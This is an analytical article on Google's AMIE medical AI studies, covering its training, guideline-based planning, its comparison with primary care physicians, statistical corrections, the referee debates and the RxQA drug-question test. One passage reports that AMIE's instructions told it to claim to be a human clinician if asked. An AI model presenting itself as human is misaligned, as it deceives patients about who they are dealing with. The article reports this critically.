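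The team joined each patient's visits into one long transcript, with the test reports in between, so that the model could learn to refer back to earlier visits. Gemini 1.5 Pro also screened the synthetic conversations for made-up facts, unsafe statements, premature diagnoses and repeated questions, and the team discarded any that failed. One check counted any attempt to prescribe drugs as a fault, whereas the Mx Agent, the other half of AMIE, is instructed to prescribe whatever is relevant.

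The second stage was reinforcement learning. The team first trained a reward model, also based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The team then adjusted the Dialogue Agent to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model was trained on 2,043 human preferences and 2,440 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but many of them were less informative than a doctor's considered choice between two answers. In 1,573 of the human examples, which covered heart disease and breast cancer, the team treated an expert's answer as better than AMIE's by default. In 2,184 of the Gemini preferences, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored an answer from AMIE against one of its own. An LLM may rate its own writing more highly, a risk that also applies to MIRA's judge and that Google's team acknowledges elsewhere in the supplement. This stage may therefore have pushed AMIE towards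 Gemini 1.5 Pro's style as well as better medicine.

The conversations in the reinforcement stage were all single visits, so AMIE's training in follow-up came from the first stage. Google has published its prompts but withholds the model's weights and the training conversations for commercial reasons, so outside researchers can check the quality of only a few example conversations.

### Replies and running notes

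Each message to the patient takes three calls to the LLM. In the first, the Dialogue Agent lists up to five things the visit still needs, or decides that the visit can end. In the second, it drafts a message with at most two or three questions. In the third, it edits the draft, for example by removing a question the patient has already answered.

The editing instructions also tell AMIE to say it is a human clinician if the subject comes up, probably because the actors in the study were not supposed to know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. A version for real patients would need a different rule.

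AMIE also keeps notes containing a patient summary, a list of possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood, and the latest management plan. The Dialogue Agent writes the first two, and the Mx Agent writes the plan. The summary has ten fields, including medicines, family history, and symptoms the patient has confirmed or denied. AMIE must not add details the patient hasn't mentioned, and it must record how symptoms have changed between visits.

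Besides these notes, AMIE's memory includes the full conversation so far, which the Dialogue Agent receives with every message. At a follow-up visit, the agent also gets the new test results, with instructions to discuss them and ask what has changed since the last visit.

### How the Mx Agent writes a plan

The guideline library has 627 documents, 527 from NICE and 100 from *BMJ Best Practice*. Together they contain about ten million tokens, far too many to read during a visit, so the Mx Agent picks a few documents and reads those in full.

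1. The Mx Agent writes up to five search queries about the patient. Its instructions tell it to consider less likely diagnoses, existing illnesses and drug interactions as well as the main problem.
2. A search program looks for matching documents, with the help of titles and summaries that an LLM wrote in advance. It ranks the NICE and BMJ documents separately and takes the best remaining one from each in turn, up to a total of 256,000 tokens.
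3. While the search runs, the Mx Agent writes four draft plans at the same time, without seeing any guidelines.
4. A final call to the LLM receives the drafts, the patient's history and the full text of the selected guidelines. The LLM analyses the case, sets goals for the plan and merges the drafts, dropping anything that doesn't fit.
5. The finished plan has separate lists for things to do during the visit, tests to order, and treatments or other recommendations. Each item can cite one or more guidelines.

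About ten documents of average length, five from each source, fit in 256,000 tokens. The team tested the search on 20 scenarios separate from the main study, each with a reference list of relevant guidelines. With 256,000 tokens, the search found more than 90% of the listed guidelines.

AMIE saves time by writing its drafts before it reads the guidelines. A draft takes about 30 seconds, and a plan based on the guidelines takes about 50. AMIE writes the drafts in parallel, so the whole process takes about 80 seconds instead of the nearly three minutes it would take to write them one after another. Google's team also found that merging drafts produced more comprehensive plans, because different drafts often contained complementary approaches. Newer models may need less of this structure.

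AMIE was slower than this when one of *Nature*'s referees tried it. The referee called it "very slow and clunky" and had trouble getting through a case. Google's team blamed the shared research servers it had used to give the referees access, and said dedicated hardware would bring AMIE closer to the pace of a normal conversation.

The planning instructions require a name, dose and purpose for every drug, and a name, sample type and purpose for every test. They also require a range of dates for the next visit. Some of the precision the specialists saw in AMIE's plans probably comes from these instructions, much as MIRA's thoroughness probably comes from its own.

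The output format accepts citations only to documents the search has found, so AMIE can't invent a guideline. Like MIRA's closed lists, this prevents only one kind of error. AMIE can still cite a real guideline for something the guideline doesn't recommend. In its commentary on the coeliac disease case in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, Google notes that the guidelines AMIE cited didn't support some items in its plan.

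### A plan for a suspected adrenal tumour

Google's team published a complete plan for Gurmeet, a fictional patient with high blood pressure, headaches and sweating. Together these suggest a pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in an adrenal gland and releases adrenaline or related hormones.

| Part of the plan | AMIE's recommendations |
|---|---|
| During the visit | Ask about the headaches, other typical symptoms and current medicines. Measure blood pressure in both arms, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature. |
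| Tests to order | A heart tracing. Blood sugar, cholesterol, thyroid and kidney tests. Metanephrines in blood and urine. A CT or MRI scan of the abdomen if the first results suggest a tumour. |
| Treatment and advice | Less salt, a healthy diet, more exercise and moderate drinking. Paracetamol for the headaches. A return visit in one to two weeks. Referral to a hormone specialist and a surgeon if tests confirm the tumour. Blood pressure checks at home and advice on when to seek urgent help. |

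The metanephrine test is the most important item in the plan. Metanephrines are breakdown products of the hormones that a pheochromocytoma releases, so high levels point to this tumour. The plan schedules the scan for after that result is back. For this test, AMIE cites the *BMJ Best Practice* page on pheochromocytoma and NICE's guideline on high blood pressure. Ten of the plan's 14 items have a citation. The other four are routine steps, such as asking about the headaches and booking the return visit.

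A referee called the pheochromocytoma case "really contrived", because this rare disease doesn't usually present so obviously, and asked what the other cases were like. Google's team replied that it had deliberately supplied plenty of early clues to test whether AMIE would recognise and investigate a diagnosis that doctors must not miss, and that the full set of scenarios included less typical and more complicated cases. Pheochromocytoma was one of the conditions in the 20 development scenarios, not in the 100 that AMIE and the doctors faced, so the objection doesn't count directly against the comparison with doctors. However, the example shows little about how AMIE plans care when the symptoms could fit several diseases.

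The same referee compared the plan with the BMJ guidance and found two things missing. One was genetic testing after the diagnosis, which matters because some of these tumours are inherited. The other was a check for hypertensive crisis, in which blood pressure is high enough to damage organs quickly. Google's team added a note to the published plan acknowledging both gaps. The team also argued that measuring blood pressure and reviewing the patient's medicines were consistent with considering a crisis.

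Genetic testing can wait until doctors have confirmed the tumour, so leaving it out of a first plan would do little immediate harm. The plan also includes a blood pressure check without a level at which Gurmeet should go to hospital, which is a more serious omission. Its advice is to seek immediate help for severe headaches, palpitations or excessive sweating, but he already has headaches and sweating. A patient could reasonably be unsure whether to go now or wait for the return visit.

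AMIE cited the BMJ page on pheochromocytoma for five of the 14 items, so the search had found the right document. The Mx Agent had the full text but still left out steps that the referee found there. Access to a guideline makes a good plan more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that AMIE will use every relevant part.

### When the plan lags behind the conversation

AMIE plans without pausing the conversation, whereas MIRA stops to plan at set points in each case. A new plan takes AMIE 80 seconds, during which a patient can send several messages. The Dialogue Agent updates the patient summary and the list of diagnoses in step with the conversation, but the Mx Agent updates the plan only every few turns, at least about four times per visit.

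The referee Cheng-Kuang Wu asked whether this could leave AMIE working with outdated information. For example, a patient might mention taking a blood thinner just after the Mx Agent recommends ibuprofen, which is risky to combine with it. For the next few turns, the transcript would include the blood thinner, but the Dialogue Agent's plan would still recommend ibuprofen.

Google's team acknowledged the lag but said it was necessary to keep response times acceptable. The team said the plan stays stable in most turns, and the Dialogue Agent can depart from it because the agent always has the latest messages. When the conversation ends, the Mx Agent also writes a final plan based on everything the patient has said. AMIE used this plan to answer the study's questions about diagnosis, tests and treatment. Wu accepted the explanation.

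The final update can correct the written plan, but if AMIE gives outdated advice near the end of a visit, the patient may leave the chat before the correction arrives. The team reported no figures on how often the plan changed or how often the final version contradicted what AMIE had told the patient. The Dialogue Agent could avoid such contradictions by withholding treatment advice until the Mx Agent has finished updating the plan. The patient would have to wait about a minute, but only once per visit.

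### Reasoning errors that did not reach the plan

The Mx Agent writes out an analysis of the case before each plan, which lets others inspect its reasoning. In one published example, a patient with depression takes the antidepressant escitalopram. The analysis recommends teaching the patient the emergency symptoms of heart attack and stroke, although neither is an expected side effect of the drug. This advice didn't appear in the final plan, which Google's team considered appropriate.

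The referee who had noticed the error asked how often such errors occurred and how often they led to a wrong answer. The team had no figures. It estimated that the study had produced at least 1,200 of these analyses, about four for each of the 300 visits, and said that having clinicians review them all would be prohibitive.

That is a fair reason not to count every error, but a random sample would have given a useful estimate. If clinicians had checked 100 analyses and found errors in ten, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. A sample could also have shown whether the errors were mostly irrelevant additions, like the one in the depression case, or more dangerous mistakes about drugs and diagnoses.

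In the next round of review, the referee argued that if errors in the reasoning sometimes come before a right answer, they will definitely lead to a wrong one in other cases. This is likely, though a single harmless example can't prove it. The specialists who rated AMIE's final plans could mark down any errors that remained in them. But the ratings don't measure how many good plans contained a mistake until the last step, when the LLM happened to leave it out. A plan like that could go wrong with a slightly different patient.

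Hidden errors also make it harder for a doctor to supervise AMIE. A doctor who finds an irrelevant warning in the analysis may distrust a good plan. A sensible analysis is only limited evidence that the plan is sound, because an LLM's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

Google's team said its main protection against such errors was to base the reasoning on guidelines and require citations. It had also tried adding components to critique the reasoning and check each citation, but they made AMIE slower and more expensive to run and improved the final plans only marginally. The team agreed with the referee that the problem mattered for real care, and wrote in the paper that AMIE was not ready to be used there.

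The team eventually agreed to publish a 2,483-page document containing the details of all 120 scenarios, AMIE's conversations and its answers to the study's questions. Wu thought this would help other researchers investigate the hidden errors. They will be able to look for mistakes in what AMIE told the actors, but the team's list of released material doesn't mention the analyses. Without those, nobody outside Google can work out how often a good plan follows from faulty reasoning.

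## AMIE and 21 primary care physicians over three visits

In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's team scored AMIE's conversations and finished plans and compared them with those of 21 PCPs who saw the same fictional patients. Each patient had three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with a PCP, for a total of 600 consultations.

### Scenarios, actors and doctors

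Clinicians in Canada and India wrote the 100 scenarios, half in each country. Twenty came from each of five specialties: cardiology, lung medicine, gastroenterology, neurology, and a combined group for obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. There were two scenarios for each of 50 conditions, from sinusitis and high blood pressure to lung cancer and multiple sclerosis. One scenario in each pair was harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses at once, or both. Every scenario had a fixed diagnosis, one relevant guideline from NICE and another from *BMJ Best Practice*, and a reference plan for each visit based on those guidelines.

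Twenty-one trained actors played the patients. An actor went through all three visits of a scenario with AMIE and all three with one PCP, in random order and without knowing which was which. The scripts separated what the patient would volunteer from what they would reveal only if asked, and listed questions for the patient to ask. In the arthritis case in *Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, one question is "Do I need any tests?", so a doctor who forgot to mention tests would get a reminder.

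The same script provides test results at the second visit even if AMIE or the PCP didn't order the tests at the first. For example, the patient might have gone to an emergency department, where someone else ordered blood tests and X-rays. This keeps the two sides comparable, but it means that the study tests how well AMIE adapts to new information, not whether its mistakes build up over time.

Eleven of the PCPs practised in Canada and ten in India. Those in Canada had a median of 11 years' experience after training, and those in India had five and a half. Each PCP handled about five scenarios. In AMIE's *Peer Review File*, Google's team confirmed that the PCPs could take notes and reread the full transcripts of earlier visits. They also had the same 627 guideline documents as AMIE throughout the study and could consult them after a chat with no time limit.

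After each visit, AMIE and the PCP filled in the same questionnaire on possible diagnoses, relevant guidelines, tests, treatments and the reasons for the plan. The PCPs typed their answers.

### How the ratings became percentages

The raters were 30 specialists, 15 from India and 15 from North America, with three for each specialty in each region. They practised rating on 20 other scenarios first. For each case, three specialists read the transcripts and questionnaires from all three visits and rated both AMIE and the PCP, without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed which was AMIE, because it wrote in polished full sentences and at least one PCP used shorthand.

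The neurology group also included joint diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis of the knee. The listed raters include neurologists but no rheumatologists, so neurologists presumably rated those plans. Their judgement of an arthritis drug carries less weight than a cardiologist's of a heart drug.

The specialists answered 15 questions about each plan. Nine were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the treatments were precise enough. The other six used scales of four or five points, and the team counted the top two points as favourable. It then took the median of the three specialists' ratings, so a plan needed favourable ratings from at least two of them.

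This gave each question a pair of results for every scenario, which the team compared using McNemar's test, as in the MIRA study. At the third visit, for example, both plans were appropriate overall in 80 scenarios, only AMIE's was in 18, only the PCP's was in one, and neither was in one. A split as uneven as 18 to 1 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

With 15 questions and three visits, the team ran 45 such tests. Even if AMIE and the PCPs were equally good, about two of the 45 could look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The team therefore corrected for the false discovery rate, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results called significant. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by 45 divided by its rank. For example, AMIE's first-visit plans included appropriate medical tests in 83% of cases, compared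 with 72% for the PCPs. The original p-value of 0.043 ranked 29th, so the corrected value is 0.043 × 45 / 29 = 0.067, and the difference is no longer significant.

One referee was puzzled that the first manuscript reported a p-value below 0.001 for a difference between 100% and 98%. While preparing an answer, the team found that the software mishandled tables in which all of AMIE's ratings were favourable, an error that affected five of the 45 tests. For follow-up advice at the second visit, AMIE scored 100% and the PCPs 97%, and the software gave a p-value of about 10^-29. The correct value is 0.25, because the ratings differed in only three cases, and all three would favour the same side by chance a quarter of the time. After the correction, two of the five results were no longer significant. The other three, on whether treatments cited a guideline, remained significant.

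### Was AMIE shown to be non-inferior?

Google's team describes AMIE in the published abstract as non-inferior to the PCPs in management reasoning. According to the supplement, the main outcome was whether a specialist rated AMIE at least as well as the PCP. An early version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), bases the claim on AMIE's scores across all 15 questions and three visits, with no significant difference in the PCPs' favour. That version's statistical methods include no margin for how much worse AMIE could be and still count as non-inferior, and neither does the explanation the team gave the referees. McNemar's test can't substitute for a margin, because it tests only for a difference.

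The published counts allow a rough check of the non-inferiority claim. AMIE's weakest result was for avoiding inappropriate tests at the third visit, where it scored 88% and the PCPs 90%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about ten points worse to six points better for AMIE. If the team had set a margin of ten points, AMIE would have met it in all 45 comparisons, though only just in this one. With a margin of five points, it would have failed in four. The claim is best supported for the overall quality of the plans, where AMIE was clearly ahead, so the choice of margin makes no difference.

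### Results at each visit

The table shows the percentage of plans rated favourably, with AMIE first and the PCPs second. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant after correction.

| Question about the plan | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overall | 95 v 72* | 96 v 80* | 98 v 81* |
| Free of significant error | 96 v 90 | 96 v 91 | 98 v 89* |
| Appropriate follow-up | 100 v 100 | 100 v 97 | 99 v 95 |
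| Relevant guidelines selected | 91 v 87 | 92 v 94 | 91 v 92 |
| No unjustified conflict with guidelines | 88 v 81 | 86 v 82 | 85 v 83 |
| **Tests** | | | |
| Appropriate ones included | 83 v 72 | 94 v 75* | 92 v 79* |
| Inappropriate ones avoided | 91 v 82 | 91 v 86 | 88 v 90 |
| Precise enough | 98 v 87* | 99 v 82* | 98 v 82* |
| Aligned with guidelines | 91 v 77* | 94 v 76* | 93 v 82* |
| Cite guidelines | 100 v 94 | 99 v 88* | 98 v 90 |
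| **Treatments** | | | |
| Appropriate ones included | 87 v 66* | 90 v 62* | 94 v 71* |
| Inappropriate ones avoided | 97 v 90 | 99 v 91* | 98 v 92 |
| Precise enough | 96 v 62* | 95 v 65* | 95 v 67* |
| Aligned with guidelines | 91 v 78* | 93 v 75* | 97 v 79* |
| Cite guidelines | 100 v 92* | 100 v 91* | 100 v 86* |

AMIE did significantly better than the PCPs in 26 of the 45 comparisons. The PCPs scored higher in three, by one or two points, but none of these differences was significant. The share of AMIE's plans that specialists considered appropriate rose slightly from the first visit to the third, while AMIE's lead over the PCPs shrank from 23 points to 17.

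The largest gaps were in treatment. PCPs' treatments were precise enough in only about two-thirds of cases, and their plans often left out an appropriate treatment. AMIE's treatments also followed the guidelines more often, by 97% to 79% at the third visit. This gap matters more than the one in citing guidelines, because AMIE's software produces citations as part of each plan.

A single specialist's ratings were evidently quite noisy, since the results changed when three specialists rated each case. In the early version of the paper, which used one specialist per case, AMIE's lead in overall appropriateness was significant only at the first visit. With three specialists, it was significant at all three visits. But AMIE's apparent lead in choosing relevant guidelines at the first visit shrank from 92% against 76% to 91% against 87%.

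### What the actors and specialists preferred

The specialists and actors also rated how well AMIE and the PCPs managed patients overall, using ten features the team drew from earlier research on how doctors make management decisions. These include weighing alternative treatments, sharing decisions with the patient, adjusting the plan and explaining the likely course of the disease. Specialists rated all ten from "Poor" to "Excellent", and actors rated seven.

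The team inferred preferences by comparing the ratings AMIE and the PCP received for the same scenario, rather than asking raters to choose between them. Counting each feature, visit and type of rater separately gives 51 comparisons. According to the early version of the paper, in the median comparison AMIE was rated higher in 42% of cases and the PCP in 8%, while 50% were tied or missing a rating. Over the three visits, preferences shifted towards the PCPs for shared decision-making, while specialists increasingly preferred AMIE for its knowledge of the illness.

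The actors also answered standard questions about the conversation. Google's team told the referees that AMIE did at least as well as the PCPs on all of them and better on most, including listening, explaining the condition and showing empathy. The specialists also preferred AMIE's history-taking, but they found the two sides' lists of possible diagnoses about equally appropriate. AMIE's advantage in this study was therefore in managing the disease and talking to the patient.

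A referee was concerned that nobody outside the team had validated the list of ten features. Google's team agreed and described the list as a pilot that needs further testing.

The specialists' ratings may also reflect how fully AMIE and the doctors answered the questionnaire. In the arthritis case, when asked what other plans would be acceptable, AMIE wrote a paragraph comparing a longer investigation in primary care with the risk of joint damage from a late referral. The PCP wrote "Rheumatoid Arthritis Canada Guidelines. All are similar." AMIE can produce such a paragraph in seconds, but a doctor has to type it after the consultation. The actors' ratings are less open to this problem because they concern the conversation.

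### An AMIE plan beside a doctor's plan

The specialists compared plans such as those from the first arthritis visit, when the patient had four months of joint pain and no test results.

| | AMIE | PCP |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | None | Temperature, heart rate, blood pressure and joints |
| Blood tests | Blood count, two markers of inflammation and two antibodies | The same, plus liver enzymes, kidney function and uric acid |
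| X-rays | Hands and feet | Hands and feet |
| Pain relief | Ibuprofen as needed, for a limited time and at a limited dose, with information on safe use. Paracetamol if it upsets her stomach. | "Analgesics, NSAIDS" |
| Further treatment | Wait for the specialist's findings | Drugs that suppress the immune system, if tests show an autoimmune disease |
| Referral | Fast-track to a rheumatologist, with reasons and a list of what to include | Rheumatologist |
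| Other advice | Educational material, a patient charity, gentle exercise, stress management and diet | None |

AMIE's plan would be easier for a colleague or the patient to follow. The PCP wrote "NSAIDS", a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, without specifying a drug, dose or duration. AMIE's entry names the drug but doesn't give a dose in milligrams either.

The PCP's tests, however, were more thorough. Kidney and liver results help a doctor decide which arthritis drugs are safe. A uric acid test helps check for gout, which AMIE had listed as a possible diagnosis without ordering the test. In the chat, the PCP asked about kidney problems, stomach ulcers and allergies before telling the patient to continue ibuprofen. AMIE didn't ask about any of these, although it did warn her about side effects in the stomach and bowel. The PCP's questions don't appear in the written treatments,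 but the specialists also had the transcripts.

### Completeness and correctness

Jacko told the Science Media Centre that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans, "rather than clear differences in clinical correctness". She therefore thought the claim that AMIE is as good as physicians, which Nature Asia also makes, should be understood in the context of how the study evaluated them.

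Much of the data supports her. The PCPs' plans were about as free of unjustified conflicts with guidelines as AMIE's. At the second visit, the PCPs avoided inappropriate treatments in 91% of cases but included the treatments that the specialists considered appropriate in only 62%.

Some of these gaps might disappear in a clinic. If two doctors each saw a patient with strep throat, one of the conditions in the study, one might write "give an antibiotic" and the other "phenoxymethylpenicillin, 500 mg four times a day for ten days". Both patients could still leave with the same prescription, because the first doctor would have to choose a drug and dose before a pharmacist could supply it. The study had no such step. But the vague entry could also come from a doctor who doesn't know the right drug. Precision is also an advantage for a system whose plans a doctor would have to review, because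 the doctor can't check a dose that isn't specified.

Over all 300 visits, the specialists also found a clinically significant error in 30 of the PCPs' plans and in ten of AMIE's. The difference was statistically significant only at the third visit, and the specialists may have counted serious omissions as errors. Even so, the threefold difference suggests that AMIE's plans, as written, were somewhat safer as well as more complete.

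### British guidelines for doctors in Canada and India

Jacko was also concerned that the comparison was uneven. Google designed AMIE to find guidelines and build its plans around them, whereas doctors don't have to work that way. A referee added that the guidelines were British but the PCPs were not, and asked whether the PCPs would have done better under their local guidelines.

Google's team acknowledged that the PCPs may not have known these guidelines well from everyday practice, but replied that doctors in other countries also use or adapt them and that the PCPs could consult them without a time limit. The team also encouraged future studies with local guidelines.

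The PCPs selected relevant guidelines about as often as AMIE did, and in the arthritis case both chose the same three, which suggests that finding the right document wasn't the main difficulty. But a typical guideline in the collection has 30 to 50 pages. AMIE can read several in under a minute, while a doctor would need hours and would normally rely on memory. Canadian doctors are more likely to remember Canadian recommendations, so the British collection probably put them at some disadvantage. That disadvantage can't easily explain why so many treatments lacked a drug name or dose, since doctors everywhere have to specify these.

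Valencia called AMIE's approach orthodox and said this may or may not help in real settings, where doctors need to be flexible and adapt to the patient. The specialists could accept a departure from a guideline if there was a good reason for it, and AMIE and the PCPs scored about the same on that question. But the reference plans also followed the guidelines, so doctors had few chances in these scenarios to show that a departure would have been better.

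### Text chat and the quality of the doctors

The PCPs had to work by text chat, as in the first AMIE study. Commenting on the arthritis case, Google's team described the PCP as more direct than AMIE but possibly abrupt, and suggested that the unfamiliar medium might be the reason. The team also noted that AMIE used more technical terms, such as "inflammatory arthritides". Text chat probably lowered the PCPs' scores for empathy and explanation more than their scores for treatment, because they wrote their plans after the chat.

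One referee, a physician, thought that the PCP in the same conversation had jumped to a conclusion without asking enough questions and didn't behave like a real doctor. Other physicians who saw the transcript agreed that it was concerning. The PCP in the second published case, about coeliac disease, seemed much more typical.

The transcript partly supports this. The PCP asked about bowel trouble, fevers, rashes and family history, then proposed tests for rheumatoid arthritis without asking which joints hurt or whether they were stiff in the morning. AMIE asked about stiffness and the location of the pain. The PCP's early guess was correct, though, and led to the right tests.

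Google's team replied that it had chosen the two cases to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides. The specialists had rated the PCP in the coeliac case higher, which fits the referee's impression. The team argued that doctors vary in real practice too, and that this variation doesn't invalidate the findings.

One weak doctor couldn't have produced the overall result. At the third visit, the specialists judged 19 of the PCPs' 100 plans inappropriate. Each PCP had about five scenarios, so even four PCPs would have had to write inappropriate plans for nearly all their patients to reach that number. It is harder to tell whether the PCPs as a group performed below their usual standard, for instance because they knew that the patients were actors and put less effort into the written plans.

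The referee wanted to see all the PCPs' responses in order to judge this. Google's team left them out of the material it agreed to release because including them would require new contracts with more than 20 clinicians. Other researchers can therefore look for weaknesses in all of AMIE's conversations, but they have only two cases from the doctors it outperformed.

### How far the raters agreed

The referees also asked whether different specialists would have reached the same conclusion. Google's team had used one rater per case in the first manuscript, and added two more in response.

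The study used Randolph's kappa to measure agreement among the specialists. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from coin tosses. With two possible answers, it is twice the share of rater pairs that agree, minus one. Kappa was above 0.8 on 41 of 46 questions, including 0.99 for whether treatments were precise enough. The lowest was 0.67, for the overall use of guidelines, which means about 84% of pairs agreed.

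These figures overstate how closely the specialists agreed, because the team compared only whether each specialist rated AMIE at least as well as the PCP. A specialist who thought AMIE much better and one who thought the two plans equally good counted as agreeing. Specialists also rarely rated the PCP higher. On whether the plan included appropriate tests, for example, the PCP alone had a favourable rating in 12 of 300 visits (4%). Three specialists who each preferred the PCP in a random 4% of visits would still agree about 92% of the time, giving a kappa of about 0.85.

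The actual kappa for that question was 1.00 after rounding, so the specialists must also have agreed on nearly all the individual cases where the PCP did better. The analysis supports the claim that AMIE was seldom worse than the PCPs, but it doesn't show how well the specialists agreed on when AMIE was better, or by how much.

Another referee comment was that raters might interpret the scales differently, with one choosing "slightly" where another would choose "somewhat". Google's team accepted that such ratings are subjective. To limit the problem, it had the same specialists rate AMIE and the PCP in each scenario, so a strict rater would be strict with both.

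### A referee's own conversation with AMIE

The referee who found AMIE slow also thought it asked too many questions, like a medical student without diagnostic skills. In the referee's view, a good doctor would have asked fewer and used each one to narrow down the possible diagnoses.

Google's team denied that AMIE usually takes a "shotgun approach", but accepted that its questioning can differ from an experienced doctor's and could be more efficient. The team also pointed out that the actors and specialists had preferred AMIE's conversations without knowing which ones were AMIE's.

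The blinded ratings are stronger evidence than one person's impression, especially one formed during a conversation with frustratingly long waits, but they don't fully answer the criticism. A specialist reading a transcript doesn't have to sit through AMIE's questions to see that it covered every topic. An actor has agreed to complete the visit, but a patient with less time might give up. Few people outside Google have been able to try this version of AMIE, and Valencia said it can't be evaluated independently because Google hasn't released it.

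## The medication test and the role of the underlying model

The specialists in the three-visit study judged AMIE's drug choices only as part of a whole plan. To test its knowledge of medicines separately, Google's team made RxQA, a set of 600 four-option multiple-choice questions. The team later gave these questions to general-purpose LLMs, and the results raise doubts about how much AMIE's special design adds.

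### How Google's team made the questions

Half of the questions come from American drug labels in openFDA, a public database, and half from the British National Formulary (BNF), a reference work for prescribers. The American labels cover 300 common drugs and 500 others picked at random. The BNF set covers 1,748 drugs, many of them less familiar, so the team expected the BNF questions to be harder.

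In the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's team describes four steps:

1. Gemini 1.5 Flash read a drug's label and drafted questions. For the longer ones, it first listed the drug's pitfalls and made up patients who might run into them.
2. Gemini checked that each question was clear and had only one right answer.
3. Gemini tried to answer the questions with and without the label. The team kept those it got right with the label and wrong without it, then drew 100 short and 200 long questions at random for each country.
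4. A pharmacist revised each question, chose the correct answer and rated the difficulty from "Trivial" to "Impossible". Four pharmacists in each country shared this work.

One published question is about a 68-year-old woman with a bee sting. She has hives, swelling and dizziness, and her blood pressure is 90/60. She also takes drugs for hay fever, diabetes and high blood pressure. The question asks for the best first dose of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and how to give it:

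- 25 mg into a muscle
- 50 mg into a vein over one minute
- 25 mg into a vein over five minutes
- 10 mg by mouth

The supplement doesn't include the answer. The American label generally limits injection into a vein to 25 mg a minute, which rules out the 50 mg dose. The third option is probably correct, because low blood pressure can slow absorption from a muscle. The question tests only one part of this patient's treatment, which is how to give a particular drug. In an emergency department she would need adrenaline first, and the question doesn't mention it.

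### AMIE's and the doctors' scores

Six PCPs took the test, three for each country's questions. They answered from memory first and then again with the relevant drug label in front of them. AMIE also took the test both ways, but had to find the right label itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 25%.

| Difficulty | Questions | AMIE, from memory | PCPs, from memory | AMIE, with references | PCPs, with references |
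|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 282 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 73.8 | 67.4 |
| Higher | 318 | 50.6 | 41.5 | 57.9 | 47.8 |
| All | 600 | 51.7 | 43.8 | 65.3 | 57.0 |

These figures match the reported scores of 58% for AMIE and 48% for the doctors on the harder questions with references. AMIE got 32 more of them right than the doctors, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003 after correction). On the easier questions, its lead of about six points was not significant (p = 0.07).

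With about 300 questions in each group, leads of ten and six points are too close together to show that AMIE's advantage grows with difficulty. Its lead over all 600 questions is a better summary, and it is also significant.

References raised both sides' scores by about 21 points on the easier questions but by only six or seven on the harder ones, which evidently required more than finding a fact in the label. The confidence intervals don't account for the possibility that three other doctors in each country might have scored quite differently.

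### Did Gemini write questions that suited it?

Wu, one of the referees, asked whether Gemini 1.5 Flash might write questions that it was good at answering. This would favour AMIE, which uses the same LLM.

In the peer-review file of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Google's team called the concern valid. It said legal considerations prevented it from using competitors' models to write questions, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had produced very similar ones. It also gave several reasons to think any bias was small. The team had excluded questions that Gemini could answer from memory, and the pharmacists had chosen the correct answers without knowing which ones Gemini preferred. Models from other companies also scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Wu accepted this reply.

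The pharmacists' work is the most convincing safeguard. The team had kept only questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered correctly with the label. After the pharmacists revised those questions, the model got about 63% right with the label, so the pharmacists must have changed many of the questions or answers.

The team's argument about excluded questions is weaker, because the filter also helped AMIE. Dropping questions that Gemini could answer from memory made the test harder for AMIE without references. But the team also dropped questions that Gemini got wrong with the label, which made the test easier for AMIE with references, the condition that produced the 58%. On the American questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the doctors both scored about 48% from memory. The label raised Gemini's score to 69% and the doctors' to 61%. Gemini may be better at using a label, but the filter could explain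 part of the difference.

Having helped to write the questions probably can't explain the whole gap between LLMs and doctors. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had no part in writing the American questions, but with the drug label they scored 72% to 77% on them, well above the doctors.

### General-purpose models on the same questions

Google's team tested these models in response to the referees. It also built a version of AMIE on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Licence restrictions prevented the team from using the British questions with other companies' models.

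| | American, from memory | American, with references | British, from memory | British, with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPs | 48.3 | 61.3 | 39.3 | 52.7 |
| AMIE (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 59.0 | 72.0 | 44.3 | 58.7 |
| AMIE (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 74.0 | 76.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 | 36.0 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 74.8 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
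| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 | | |
| o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 | | |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 | | |

AMIE's training and design clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash answer from memory, raising its score by 11 points on the American questions and eight on the British ones. With references, the gains shrank to three points and one point, respectively. But AMIE had the harder task there, because the team gave the general-purpose models the right label, while AMIE had to search for it.

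AMIE's additions to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its scores by less than two points in every column. Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own, answering from memory, did about as well as the original AMIE with references. In a passage added to the paper's discussion, Google's team called the newer models "largely comparable" to the original AMIE. That is fair for the scores with references, but from memory Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5 scored 11 to 14 points higher than the original AMIE on the American questions.

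The strongest models all levelled off at about 76% on the American questions, even with the label. If the label contained all the answers, these models should have scored much higher. Some questions may depend on judgement that the label doesn't supply, and some of the official answers may be debatable or wrong, since a single pharmacist chose each one. RxQA can therefore show that a model knows more about drugs than these doctors did, but it is a poor way to rank the best models.

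### Tests with parts of AMIE removed

A referee had argued from the start that the paper didn't show where AMIE's abilities came from. Google had changed the LLM, the medical training and the overall design since the first AMIE study, and any of these could explain the results. The referee and *Nature*'s editor both asked for tests with individual parts removed.

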